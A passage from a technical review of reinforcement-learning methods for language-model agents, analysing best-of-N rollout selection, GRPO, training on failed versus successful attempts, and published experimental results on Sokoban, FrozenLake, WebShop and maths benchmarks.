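This formula uses only the rank of each attempt, so best-of-N selection does not depend on how much better the best attempt was. Doubling every return, or narrowing the gaps between the top returns without changing their order, would leave the same attempt selected.

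That indifference can lead a policy to prefer the worse option. Suppose an agent can take a safe action that always returns 0.75, or a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.3. If the policy tries each half the time, 50% of attempts return 0.75, 15% return 1 and 35% return 0. The top half then consists of all the winning gambles and most of the safe attempts, with every losing gamble discarded. GRPO on this half gives the winning gambles a positive advantage and the safe attempts a negative one, which trains the policy to gamble more, whereas GRPO on all the attempts would train it to gamble less.

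This can't happen with returns of 0 and 1, where every weight in the table is zero or positive and selection never lowers a task's success rate. It requires both graded returns and randomness, which the task rewards in Djuhera and colleagues' experiments don't combine. Sokoban has graded returns but no randomness, and FrozenLake has randomness but gives a reward only at the goal. An agent whose actions have uncertain costs or profits could well have both.

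### How far selection moves the training data

The usual measure of the change is the KL divergence between the selected attempts and the policy's own. Averaging the logarithm of the density ratio $N F^{N-1}$ over the selected attempts gives

$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Keeping only the best of 32 attempts gives a divergence from the policy of about 2.5. Keeping the best 16 holds the data considerably closer to the policy. In large groups, keeping the top half makes every attempt in that half twice as common and removes the rest, so the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

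*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the divergence formula for the single best attempt, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, a model gives one of two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases.

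The formula log N − (N−1)/N, for the KL divergence between the selected attempts and the original policy, is nearly exact when the same output rarely appears twice among the N samples. Agents seldom repeat an attempt exactly, but when returns are 0 or 1, all successes rank equally, and these ties also make the formula overestimate the divergence. At the WebShop model's initial success rate of 3%, keeping one attempt of 32 gives a divergence of about 1.5, while the formula gives 2.5.

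### Why the update is biased

An estimate is unbiased if its average equals the quantity it is meant to estimate. Plain REINFORCE meets this standard for the gradient of expected return, with or without a baseline. The score $S$ averages to zero over all the attempts a policy might make, but not over the kept ones. With returns of 0 and 1, its average among those is

$$\frac{q-p}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla p,$$

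which points towards success whenever selection has raised the share of successes. Merely making all the kept attempts more likely, with no regard to their returns, would already improve the policy.

Selection also makes the baseline affect the objective. If a task's success rate $p$ is 50% and every kept attempt succeeds, a constant baseline of 0.5 gives an average update of $\nabla p$, the same as plain REINFORCE, and a baseline of 1 gives no update. Under plain sampling, both baselines would give the same average update.

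Reweighting the kept attempts can't fully reverse selection's effect on the objective. In a large group, attempts from the bottom half are never selected, and no weighting of the kept attempts can replace them. A full correction would also restore the ordinary objective, which selection was meant to change.

Djuhera and colleagues say that their method should not be read as an unbiased estimate of the ordinary policy gradient. They describe it as a way of improving the policy, in the spirit of Expert Iteration. On this view, the method removes some low-return attempts on purpose.

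They give two reasons for thinking the bias is tolerable. The current policy proposes every action, so the data never contains behaviour wholly foreign to it. PPO and GRPO also clip their updates, but this reason is weaker because clipping doesn't account for the discarded attempts. They measured how far the data has moved only for beam search, so the case for tolerating the bias under the top-16 rule depends on the general argument and on whether training works.

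### Training on the best of N and training for the best of k

A trainer can also use many attempts to pursue a different goal, a policy whose best attempt out of k is good. The measure is max@k, the expected highest return among k attempts. With returns of 0 and 1 it is the same as pass@k, whose gradient is

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.$$

For k = 32, the weight is about 23 at a success rate of 1%, close to the 27.5 for imitating one success from 32. At 50%, it is practically zero, compared with 2 for imitation. A task with a 50% success rate is almost certain to be solved if the user makes 32 attempts and keeps the best, but it still fails half the time if the user makes only one.

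*The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gradient of max@k from every subset of k attempts within a larger group. Each subset's score is its highest return, and every attempt in the subset gets credit for that score, including the failures. Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the sneaker task and k is 2, which gives six pairs. If one attempt succeeds, it belongs to three successful pairs and each failure belongs to one, so the success gets three times the credit of a failure. If three attempts succeed, every pair contains a success, so all four attempts get the same credit and the policy learns nothing from the group.

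Ordinary reinforcement learning can improve a model's first attempt at the expense of its best one, which is a reason to train for the best of several attempts instead. When Bagirov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with plain GRPO, its pass@1 on a set of programming contests rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but its pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. Their own objective raised max@k by up to 3.7 points over the methods they compared it with.

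*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) combines the max@k objectives for every k instead of choosing a single k. Its objective is the logarithm of the probability that an attempt's return exceeds a threshold, averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1. The gradient of this objective is the sum of the max@k gradients for every k, each divided by k, so it extends the $\log p$ result to graded returns.

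Each threshold has one unit of credit, which all the attempts above it share equally. If four attempts return 0, 0, 0.75 and 1, the last two split the credit for thresholds up to 0.75, and the best one alone gets the credit for thresholds from 0.75 to 1, for totals of 0.375 and 0.625. The method then subtracts the group's average credit from each attempt's total, so the two failures stay in the update with negative advantages. In maze navigation, it learned when the starting policy had a success rate of 0.01%, where methods that maximize expected reward failed.

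Djuhera and colleagues want a policy that succeeds without search after training, and they test it that way. They use the 32 attempts to produce better training data, so a policy that still needed 32 attempts to find the sneakers would not meet their goal.

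## How much selecting finished attempts improves training

The weights derived above suggest that keeping the best half of the attempts should help on hard tasks and do little good, or some harm, on easy ones. Djuhera and colleagues measured the overall effect by training the same models with and without the selection step.

### Success rates with and without selection

They trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, on Sokoban and FrozenLake, and only the larger one on WebShop. The baseline generates 16 attempts at each task, while the best-of-N version generates 32. Both apply instance filtering. They ran each setting three times and tested the trained models without search on 256 held-out tasks per environment. The table gives success rates in percent, with the standard deviation across runs.

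| Model and task | Before training | Instance filtering | Best 16 of 32 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, Sokoban | 8.9 | 29.0 ± 1.7 | 33.3 ± 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.5B, FrozenLake | 6.4 | 19.7 ± 1.8 | 25.0 ± 1.6 | 5.3 |
| 3B, Sokoban | 16.0 | 43.7 ± 1.6 | 47.7 ± 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 3B, FrozenLake | 12.7 | 48.7 ± 1.9 | 51.0 ± 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 3B, WebShop | 3.0 | 70.3 ± 1.8 | 73.3 ± 1.5 | 3.0 |

Selection raised the average in all five comparisons, but by small amounts. A gain of 2.3 points on 256 tasks is about six more tasks solved. With three runs per method, a gap must be about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level in a t-test. Both Sokoban gains and the 0.5B FrozenLake gain are significant, at 3.2 to 3.8 standard errors, but the 3B gains on FrozenLake and WebShop are not, at 1.6 and 2.2.

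The gains fit the earlier calculation reasonably well, but they support it only weakly because the differences between them are within the noise. The largest gain came from the small model on FrozenLake, whose success rate never got far above 20%. The two 3B models trained with GRPO spent part of their training at success rates where the top-16 rule removes much of the signal. On Sokoban, where training used PPO and graded returns, both model sizes improved by about 4 points.

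Selection did not reliably make the agents more concise. The 3B model's average response on WebShop fell from 519 to 504 tokens, and its average number of turns fell from 6.8 to 6.5, but the 0.5B model's average response on FrozenLake grew from 157 to 182 tokens. These averages include both successes and failures. Successful attempts often end sooner, so part of any reduction may reflect the higher success rate.

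The rule also does not seem to have destabilized training. For the 3B model on Sokoban, the entropy of its outputs fell about as smoothly as under the baseline, and there were no large gradient spikes.

### The comparison at an equal number of attempts

The best-of-N version generates twice as many attempts as the baseline, so some of its advantage might come from the extra sampling. Djuhera and colleagues therefore also ran instance filtering with 32 and 64 generated attempts per task, still training on 16. They did this only for the 3B model, so the largest gain in the first table has no equal-budget control.

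| Task (3B) | Filtering, 16 generated | Filtering, 32 generated | Filtering, 64 generated | Best 16 of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 43.7 | 44.8 | 45.2 | 47.7 |
| FrozenLake | 48.7 | 49.5 | 49.8 | 51.0 |
| WebShop | 70.3 | 72.1 | 72.8 | 73.3 |

At 32 attempts each, selecting by return adds 2.9 points on Sokoban, 1.5 on FrozenLake and 1.2 on WebShop. The standard deviations across runs are between 1.5 and 1.7, and none of the three differences is significant at the 5% level. However, all three favor selection, and best-of-N also scores higher than the baseline that generates 64 attempts.

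These gaps are hard to interpret because Djuhera and colleagues do not say how the baseline picks 16 attempts from 32. If it picked those with the highest returns, it would be the same as the best-of-N method, and the gaps would be noise. If it picked at random, the extra attempts would not help. Xu and colleagues point out that training on a random subset gives the same update, on average, as generating only that many attempts. The three baseline columns would then measure the same method three times, and averaging them would put the benefit of selection at 3.1 points on Sokoban, 1.7 on FrozenLake and 1.6 on WebShop.

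The baseline's results don't fit random picking very well, though, because its success rate rises with the number of generated attempts in all three environments. If the extra attempts had no effect, that order would appear by chance one time in six in each environment, and one time in 216 in all three. The baseline may have used the extra attempts in some way that the description leaves out. Either way, this comparison supports at most a gain of 1 to 3 points from selection itself.

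Xu and colleagues compared four rules for choosing which answers to train on. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote 64 answers to each school maths problem, and GRPO trained it on 16 of them. The rules picked answers at random, at even intervals across the reward ranking, from the top of the ranking, or from both ends, which is their own maximum-variance rule. Maximum variance gave the highest test accuracy throughout training, and they warn that keeping only the highest-reward answers can significantly degrade performance.

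That test is close to a worst case for the top-L rule. The rule keeps a quarter of the answers, so with rewards of 0 and 1, a model that solves a problem at least 25% of the time is expected to produce enough correct answers to fill the kept group. A 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on school maths problems is often much higher. The rewards in this experiment also included points for formatting, which would leave small differences between correct answers. Djuhera and colleagues' experiments gave agents harder tasks and kept half of the attempts, so the damage there should be smaller.

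### Fewer steps, but usually more hours

Training with best-of-N selection converged in fewer steps in every setting, but each step took longer and the total time usually rose. Each pair of numbers in the table lists instance filtering with 16 generated attempts first and the best 16 of 32 second.

| Model and task | Steps to convergence | Hours to convergence | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
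| 0.5B, Sokoban | 180 → 120 | 1.54 → 1.51 | −2% |
| 0.5B, FrozenLake | 120 → 100 | 0.80 → 1.32 | +65% |
| 3B, Sokoban | 180 → 150 | 1.99 → 2.53 | +27% |
| 3B, FrozenLake | 170 → 140 | 1.57 → 2.43 | +55% |
| 3B, WebShop | 85 → 70 | 5.31 → 6.83 | +29% |

Dividing hours by steps shows that a best-of-N step took 1.5 to 2 times as long as a baseline step. Best-of-N therefore needed a third to a half fewer steps to match the baseline's total time, and the reduction was that large only for the small model on Sokoban. Djuhera and colleagues also estimate total compute, which for the 3B model on FrozenLake rises from 2.82 to 4.37 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP here is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). Their estimates equal about 1.8 exaFLOPs per hour in every row, so they add little to the comparison of hours.

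The extra hours produce a somewhat better policy, whereas a converged baseline would probably gain little from training longer. Whether a gain of a few points in success rate justifies about 30 to 55% more training time for the 3B model depends on the alternatives. One alternative, beam search, selects during the attempt and reached 60.7% on FrozenLake in 1.45 hours.

Djuhera and colleagues give no training times for instance filtering with 32 attempts, so readers can't compare the two methods at equal training time. They say larger search budgets brought diminishing returns for best-of-N but omit the results, so 16 of 32 is the only setting with published numbers.

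### Selecting by length instead of return

Shrivastava and colleagues developed GFPO to shorten a model's reasoning without losing accuracy. During the original GRPO training of Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning model, responses grew from about 4,000 to 14,000 tokens in 100 steps.

The GFPO runs used the same maths problems as the GRPO baseline and also lasted 100 steps, with groups of 8, 16 or 24 responses. GFPO learned from at most 8 responses per group, and the baseline learned from all 8 in its group, so GFPO never used more responses per update than the baseline.

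They measured how much of the length added by GRPO each variant removed. On the 2025 AIME, a maths competition, the average response was 10,900 tokens before reinforcement learning and 14,800 after GRPO. Keeping the shortest 4 of 24 responses reduced the average to 13,000, which removed 46% of the increase. The table shows this variant's results on all five benchmarks, with lengths in thousands of tokens and accuracy in percent.

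| Benchmark | Length before RL | Length, GRPO | Length, shortest 4 of 24 | Increase removed | Accuracy, GRPO → GFPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 10.9 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 46% | 72.4 → 70.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.1 | 13.3 | 11.3 | 60% | 77.7 → 76.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 6.6 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 57% | 67.5 → 68.1 |
| Omni-MATH | 9.6 | 12.7 | 10.5 | 71% | 86.0 → 87.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 10.3 | 13.9 | 11.8 | 57% | 56.7 → 59.2 |

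The 46 to 71% reduction applies only to the added length. Total length fell by 12 to 22%, which is still a useful saving on every future request.

Average accuracy was practically unchanged, at 72.1% for GRPO and 72.3% for this variant, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test found no significant difference on any benchmark. However, all nine GFPO variants scored 1.6 to 3.9 points below GRPO on AIME 2025. That benchmark has only 30 questions, so the test could easily miss a small loss.

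Oversampling was essential for reducing length. Keeping the shortest 6 of 8 responses removed only 5% of the added length on average, compared with 30% for 8 of 16 and 54% for 8 of 24. Keeping the 8 of 16 with the highest reward per token removed 71 to 85% of the added length, with an average accuracy of 71.7%. A variant that kept fewer responses on easy questions than on hard ones removed 46%, with an average accuracy of 72.9%.

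### Why the choice of property matters

GRPO's advantage already depends on the return, so selecting attempts by return adds no new information about them for the optimizer. Selecting by a different property can add information while keeping the contrast between successes and failures.

Suppose a model writes 8 short and 8 long answers to a question. Four of the short answers and six of the long ones are correct. Plain GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. The advantages add up to about +2.1 for the long answers and −2.1 for the short ones, so if we treat each answer as a single choice, the update shifts the policy towards long answers.

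If the trainer keeps the 8 shortest answers, four are correct, with an advantage of +1, and four are wrong, with an advantage of −1. The model still learns to prefer correct answers, but the long answers no longer contribute. Keeping the 8 answers with the highest returns would leave only correct answers, all with an advantage of zero, so the model would learn nothing.

Selecting the shortest answers works mainly by no longer rewarding long ones, without directly penalizing them. This can backfire when the long answers are mostly wrong, because plain GRPO would then have trained the model toward shorter answers, and the filter removes that effect.

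A failed replication suggests that this happens in practice. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained two models, of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on the shortest 8 of 16 answers. The outputs ended up longer than with no length control, especially late in training. They seemed shorter early on because the logged average excluded the long answers that the filter had removed. The researchers suspect that the models could no longer learn from long wrong answers.

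Nohara and colleagues' training also differed from the original in two ways that probably matter. Shrivastava and colleagues used a reward that already penalized long correct answers, though too weakly to stop answers from growing. They also kept a small KL penalty, which they say the shortest-answer variant relies on to make late tokens less likely. Nohara and colleagues used neither penalty, so theirs was a stricter test of filtering on a property that is absent from the reward. In their test, the filter alone did not control length.

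Nohara and colleagues did not try ranking by reward per token, which may avoid the problem because it can keep some long wrong answers in the group and give them strongly negative advantages.

The account is also too simple for Phi-4 itself. On 72% of the AIME 2025 questions to which the GRPO-trained model gave both right and wrong answers, longer answers were more likely to be wrong. By the reasoning in my example, GRPO should have favored shorter answers on most questions, yet the responses grew longer. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the loss function is responsible. It counts every token equally, so a long correct answer gets more total reinforcement than a short one.

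### Selecting agents' attempts by progress and quality

In one experiment, Djuhera and colleagues selected an agent's finished attempts by ranking them on a progress score instead of the return, but still trained on the original reward. On FrozenLake, the score measures distance to the goal and penalizes falling into a hole. On WebShop, it rewards both milestones, such as reaching a product page, and overlap between the request and the text on the page.

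This raised the 3B model's success rate to 55.6% on FrozenLake and 79.2% on WebShop. These rates are 6.9 and 8.9 points higher than with instance filtering, and the gains are about three times those from selecting by return. Djuhera and colleagues do not state how many attempts this version generated, so the methods may have used different numbers of attempts.

Ties are a likely reason for the difference, since a progress score can rank failures that all have a return of 0. The score may also rank a promising failure above a slow success, which would leave some contrast in groups where most attempts succeed. However, someone has to design the score, and the FrozenLake version requires the locations of the goal and the holes.

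Training recipes for other agents also select attempts by more than their return. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) trains models of 14 and 32 billion parameters to solve problems with coding tools. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so a correct attempt with several failed tool calls gets the same reward as one with none. The trainer generates twice as many attempts as it needs and keeps half. With this selection, tool errors in successful attempts fell significantly, reasoning performance improved and responses became shorter.

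*PyVision-RL* (2026), a training recipe for agents that work with images, also oversamples. It discards groups whose rewards are all equal and attempts where interaction with the environment broke down, then favours attempts of moderate difficulty.

Removing some successful attempts can improve training. *GRPODropout* (2026) removes some of those to which the policy already assigns high probability. Across three model sizes and ten benchmarks, this outperformed plain GRPO while using fewer attempts in each update. The top-L rule cannot select attempts this way because it does not distinguish a routine success from a rare one when their returns are equal.

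### Tests on larger and more varied agents

No one seems to have directly tested selection by return on a larger agent. Djuhera and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on household tasks and on tasks across several simulated apps, but the only selection method they tested in those experiments was beam search.

The closest tests keep failed attempts in the training data. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters to call external software tools. Only about 20% of their tasks produced attempts with different rewards. They skipped tasks that the model had recently solved on every attempt, and kept the attempts with the highest and lowest rewards from the other tasks. Training reached performance comparable to plain GRPO 1.7 times faster on single-turn tasks and 2.6 times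 faster on multi-turn tasks. They report these speedups for the two changes together, so we don't know how much came from selecting attempts.

Their selection saved time because updates took 3 to 5 times as long as generating the attempts, so using fewer attempts per update shortened the slowest step. Djuhera and colleagues' version of best-of-N needs extra compute because it doubles the generation while keeping the number of training attempts fixed.

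Liu and colleagues also show how easily scores change for reasons other than selection. Changing only the random seed shifted multi-turn results by up to about 3 points. A revised system prompt raised their 4-billion-parameter model from 22.7% to 37.2% on multi-turn tasks before any training. Their benchmark differs from those in TSR, and Djuhera and colleagues held the evaluation fixed, but a difference of 1 to 3 points averaged over three runs is small by this standard.

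In *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) train coding agents by scoring unfinished attempts, giving the promising ones more continuations and stopping the weakest early. They keep the stopped attempts in the GRPO group as negative examples, and argue that always selecting the highest-scoring action can discard failures the policy could have learned from. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the method improved results by up to 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks.

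## What is lost when failed attempts are thrown away

Best-of-N selection discards the lowest-ranked attempts, which on hard tasks are all failures. A failed attempt doesn't show the policy what to do, but training the policy to make the failed actions less likely shifts probability to other actions, which affects how varied the policy stays.

### What a penalized failure does

Suppose the agent has opened the sneaker page. It has a 60% chance of clicking "Buy" at once, which fails because it hasn't chosen a colour. It has a 30% chance of choosing the colour and a 10% chance of reading the description first, and both of these lead to a correct purchase.

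A language model gives each option a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive how one update moves the logits. Up to a factor shared by all the options, rewarding the sampled option $y$ changes them by

$$\Delta z_y = 1-\pi_y,\qquad \Delta z_v=-\pi_v\ \text{ for every other option } v,$$

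and penalizing it reverses both signs. The table applies one such update, with a step size of 1, to the sneaker page.

| | Buy at once | Choose colour | Read description first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After penalizing one "Buy" | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| After rewarding one colour choice | 32% | 59% | 9% |

Penalizing a failed attempt raises the probability of both correct routes, and the likelier one gains more. Rewarding a successful attempt raises the probability of only the route the agent took and lowers that of every other route, including the other correct one.

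The factor $1-\pi_y$ also means that a penalty barely affects a token whose probability was already close to 1. Zhu and colleagues point out that this protects ordinary grammar and phrasing, which appear in wrong answers as much as in right ones. The weakness is that a penalty redistributes probability only according to the policy's existing probabilities, so if all the likely alternatives are also bad, it raises those.

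### Why winners alone narrow the policy

It would be natural to conclude that rewards and penalties pull the policy in different directions. On average they don't. With returns of 0 and 1, training on successes alone is REINFORCE with a baseline of 0, and training on failures alone is REINFORCE with a baseline of 1. A constant baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, so both raise the success rate equally fast on average. (This assumes one update per batch and a trainer that divides by the total number of attempts.)

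Training on successes and training on failures differ in noise. Suppose training has eliminated the premature "Buy", and the two correct routes each have a probability of 50%. Every attempt now succeeds, but a trainer that rewards successes still reinforces whichever route it sampled. One update of the same size as before raises that route's probability to 73%, so the next attempt will probably repeat it. Averaged over many training runs, these changes cancel out, but any single run tends to drift towards one route and stay there. A trainer that uses only failures has nothing to update on, so both probabilities stay at 50%.

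How much selection narrows the policy depends on the optimizer. Imitating the winning trajectories narrows it most. GRPO narrows it least, because it gets no training signal from groups that contain only successes, and PPO falls in between.

### RAFT against GRPO

Xiong and colleagues compared imitating only successful responses with full reinforcement learning on maths problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on Numina-Math, which has about 860,000 problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad problems. In each iteration, they drew 1,024 problems and sampled four responses to each. They tuned every algorithm separately and tested on three benchmarks (Math500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench), averaging over 16 responses per problem. The table gives mean accuracy in percent.

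| Algorithm | What it trains on | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Correct responses | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Correct responses, with clipping | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | All responses | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | All responses, +1 or −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | All responses, relative to the group | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Reinforce on mixed groups only | 56.4 | 28.5 |

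Discarding failed attempts lowered final accuracy only slightly. RAFT++, which never trains on a wrong answer, finished 0.2 points behind GRPO on the larger model and 0.8 points behind on the smaller one.

In the training curves, RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell much more quickly under RAFT++, and progress slowed once entropy was low. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on failed attempts helps mainly by keeping the policy exploring.

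Training on failures may not be the only way to preserve entropy. When Xiong and colleagues raised RAFT++'s upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 on the Llama model, entropy stayed higher and late training improved. The usual limit stops a token with probability 0.01 at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08, so raising the limit mostly benefits unlikely tokens.

They also tested variants of Reinforce on the Llama model to find out why GRPO beats plain Reinforce. Dropping problems on which all four responses were wrong raised training reward by far the most. Dropping the all-correct ones did little, and dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. They therefore attribute most of GRPO's advantage to ignoring all-wrong groups. This makes sense because Reinforce gives every wrong response −1, even when the group contains no correct one. At the Llama model's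 starting accuracy of 13%, about 57% of groups of four would contain no correct response if all problems were equally hard.

However, another variant they tested doesn't fit this explanation. It subtracted the group's mean reward, which also gives an all-wrong group an advantage of zero, but it did not improve reward. The explanation is therefore plausible but not settled. In any case, the ablation is evidence against penalizing failures when there is no success to compare them with. It doesn't show that the failures in mixed groups are useless.

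### Only successes or only failures

In a cleaner experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems with eight answers to each, updating the model on only the correct answers or only the incorrect ones. They then sampled 256 answers per test problem to measure pass@k. Their own method, Weighted-REINFORCE, uses both kinds of answer but multiplies the reward for correct ones by 0.1. Each cell below gives pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

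| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2, 96.9 | 6.1, 46.7 | 41.0, 100.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1, 91.2 | 11.6, 43.3 | 62.6, 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7, 96.9 | 10.0, 53.3 | 60.9, 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6, 96.3 | 8.5, 43.3 | 62.0, 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3, 95.5 | 10.3, 50.0 | 61.7, 97.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6, 96.7 | 10.6, 56.7 | 62.0, 97.5 |

The model trained only on failed attempts came within two points of the best pass@1 on each benchmark and lost nothing at pass@256. The model trained only on successes also improved at pass@1, but with just four attempts per MATH problem it scored 81.6%, below the untrained model's 83.7%. Training only on successes also reduced entropy quickly, while training only on failures kept it close to the starting level. The MATH figures are the most reliable, because a single AIME 2025 problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

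The two objectives have the same average gradient, so these differences need an explanation. Sampling noise may explain them. Another possible explanation is that Zhu and colleagues made several updates from each batch, which makes the average gradients unequal.

Failures-only training has limits too. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of updates, which didn't happen with Weighted-REINFORCE. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and got a much less flattering picture:

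- On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, either kind of answer alone improved the model, but less than both together. Failures-only training merely matched the pass@32 of DAPO, which uses both.
- On a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, either kind alone made the model worse.
- On Qwen3-8B-Base, successes-only training taught the model to guess answers without any reasoning. Failures-only training kept pushing probability onto unlikely tokens until the output turned into garbled text.

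Zhu and colleagues' striking result therefore seems to depend on a model that is already strong at maths. The milder claim, that failures should get more weight than successes, held up better. In Tang and colleagues' tests, Weighted-REINFORCE beat DAPO by about one point on average for each of the three models. That margin is thin, given that they report each method's best checkpoint on the test benchmarks themselves. When they varied the weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving successes half the weight of failures worked best.

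Some loss at high k may be unavoidable whichever answers the trainer uses. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as shifting probability among strategies that many problems share. It proves that once strategies specialize, any update that raises average pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. If the success rate falls on the hardest problems, the untrained model eventually overtakes the trained one as k grows. GRPO's results on MATH follow that pattern, with pass@1 rising 13 points and pass@256 falling 1.4, but the drop at pass@256 was four times as large when training used only successes.

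All of these experiments used single-answer problems, mostly in maths. Tang and colleagues list agents among the things they didn't test.

### Keeping both ends of the ranking

If failures are worth keeping but updates are resource-intensive, a trainer can select some failures and some successes. Xu and colleagues do this in PODS (Policy Optimization with Down-Sampling), which generates $n$ answers to a problem and uses the maximum-variance rule described earlier to choose $m$ of them for training.

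The subset of $m$ answers with the highest reward variance provably consists of those with the $k$ highest rewards and the $m-k$ lowest, for some $k$. This avoids checking every subset, which would be impossible. If a subset includes one answer but leaves out another whose reward is further from the subset's mean on the same side, swapping the two can't reduce the variance. Repeating such swaps leaves only answers from the two ends of the reward range. The algorithm therefore sorts the rewards, tries each value of $k$ from 0 to $m$, and keeps the subset with the highest variance. Running totals make each trial fast, so the whole procedure takes time proportional to $n\log n$.

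When rewards are 0 or 1, the selection method can take the $m/2$ attempts with the highest rewards and the $m/2$ with the lowest, without trying different splits. The proof that this is optimal covers three cases. If there are at most $m/2$ successes, the best subset includes all of them and fills the remaining places with failures. If there are at most $m/2$ failures, it includes all of those and fills the rest with successes. Otherwise it takes $m/2$ of each.

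The top-L rule gives the same mix in the first of these cases and a different one in the other two. For 32 attempts, of which the trainer keeps 16, the numbers of successes and failures in the kept group are:

| Successes among the 32 | Best 16 | Maximum variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, 12 | 4, 12 |
| 8 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| 12 | 12, 4 | 8, 8 |
| 16 | 16, 0 | 8, 8 |
| 24 | 16, 0 | 8, 8 |
| 28 | 16, 0 | 12, 4 |

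On tasks that the policy solves up to a quarter of the time, choosing the top L trajectories loses nothing compared with choosing for maximum variance. Above that rate, the top-L rule discards failures that GRPO could have used. Djuhera and colleagues did not include maximum variance among their baselines. Their small model on FrozenLake, which ended at a 25% success rate, would probably have gained little from it, but their larger model on WebShop, at 73%, might have gained more.

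Maximum variance also did best in the comparison of selection rules described earlier. Xu and colleagues compared PODS with ordinary GRPO on six combinations of model, hardware and subject, and PODS reached 99% of GRPO's peak accuracy 1.7 to 3.0 times faster. The larger update may explain some of the 3.0 speedup, because their list of hyperparameters shows PODS training on 16 answers per update in that setting and the baseline on 8. The other speedups were between 1.7 and 2.0.

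Their experiments also suggest how many answers to generate and how many to train on. With 16 answers in each update, generating more than 64 stopped improving results, and going beyond 128 made them worse because generation took too long. Training on fewer answers did little harm until the number fell to about 4. They recommend generating two to four times as many answers as the update uses. Djuhera and colleagues are at the low end of that range, generating 32 answers and training on 16.

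Xu and colleagues found that computing GRPO's mean and standard deviation after selection worked better than computing them before, but they tested this only for the maximum-variance rule. The choice would have a larger effect for the top-L rule. If 16 of 32 attempts succeed and the rule keeps only successes, computing the statistics from all 32 would give each kept attempt an advantage of +1 instead of 0. These groups would then contribute to training, but the model would only be imitating successes, with the drift described above.

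### When a success is less reliable than a failure

Everything so far assumes that the reward is right. Many automatic checks can reliably identify only wrong answers. A program that passes a test may still be wrong in ways the test doesn't cover. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. Among programs by the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that passed the public tests, 21% were wrong on one coding benchmark, CodeContests, and 65% on another, TACO.

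Choosing winners makes this worse, because it fills the training data with whatever gets past the check. Xu, He and colleagues' method, NOPO, instead trains only on failures. The penalty on a failed answer shrinks as the answer's probability falls below what a reference model gave it. NOPO also multiplies each penalty by the share of the group that passed, so a group with no passing answer has no effect. Their reason, which Xiong and colleagues' ablation also suggests, is that when every answer fails, nothing indicates which answers should become more likely.

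NOPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average pass@16 across five code, logic and maths benchmarks from 46.9% to 52.9%, while GRPO reached 48.9% and Weighted-REINFORCE reached 50.7%. It also beat GRPO by about 4 points on the 8-billion-parameter model. Djuhera and colleagues want their agents to succeed in a single attempt, and pass@16 doesn't show how often that happens. WebShop and the grid games also check success exactly, so this argument matters more for agents that write software or do research.

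### Correct steps inside failed attempts

There is also a serious argument for discarding failed attempts. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a label based only on the final answer may be too coarse for failures, and that unlearning wrong answers is less stable than imitating right ones. The coarse label is a bigger problem for agents, because a failed attempt may consist mostly of good actions.

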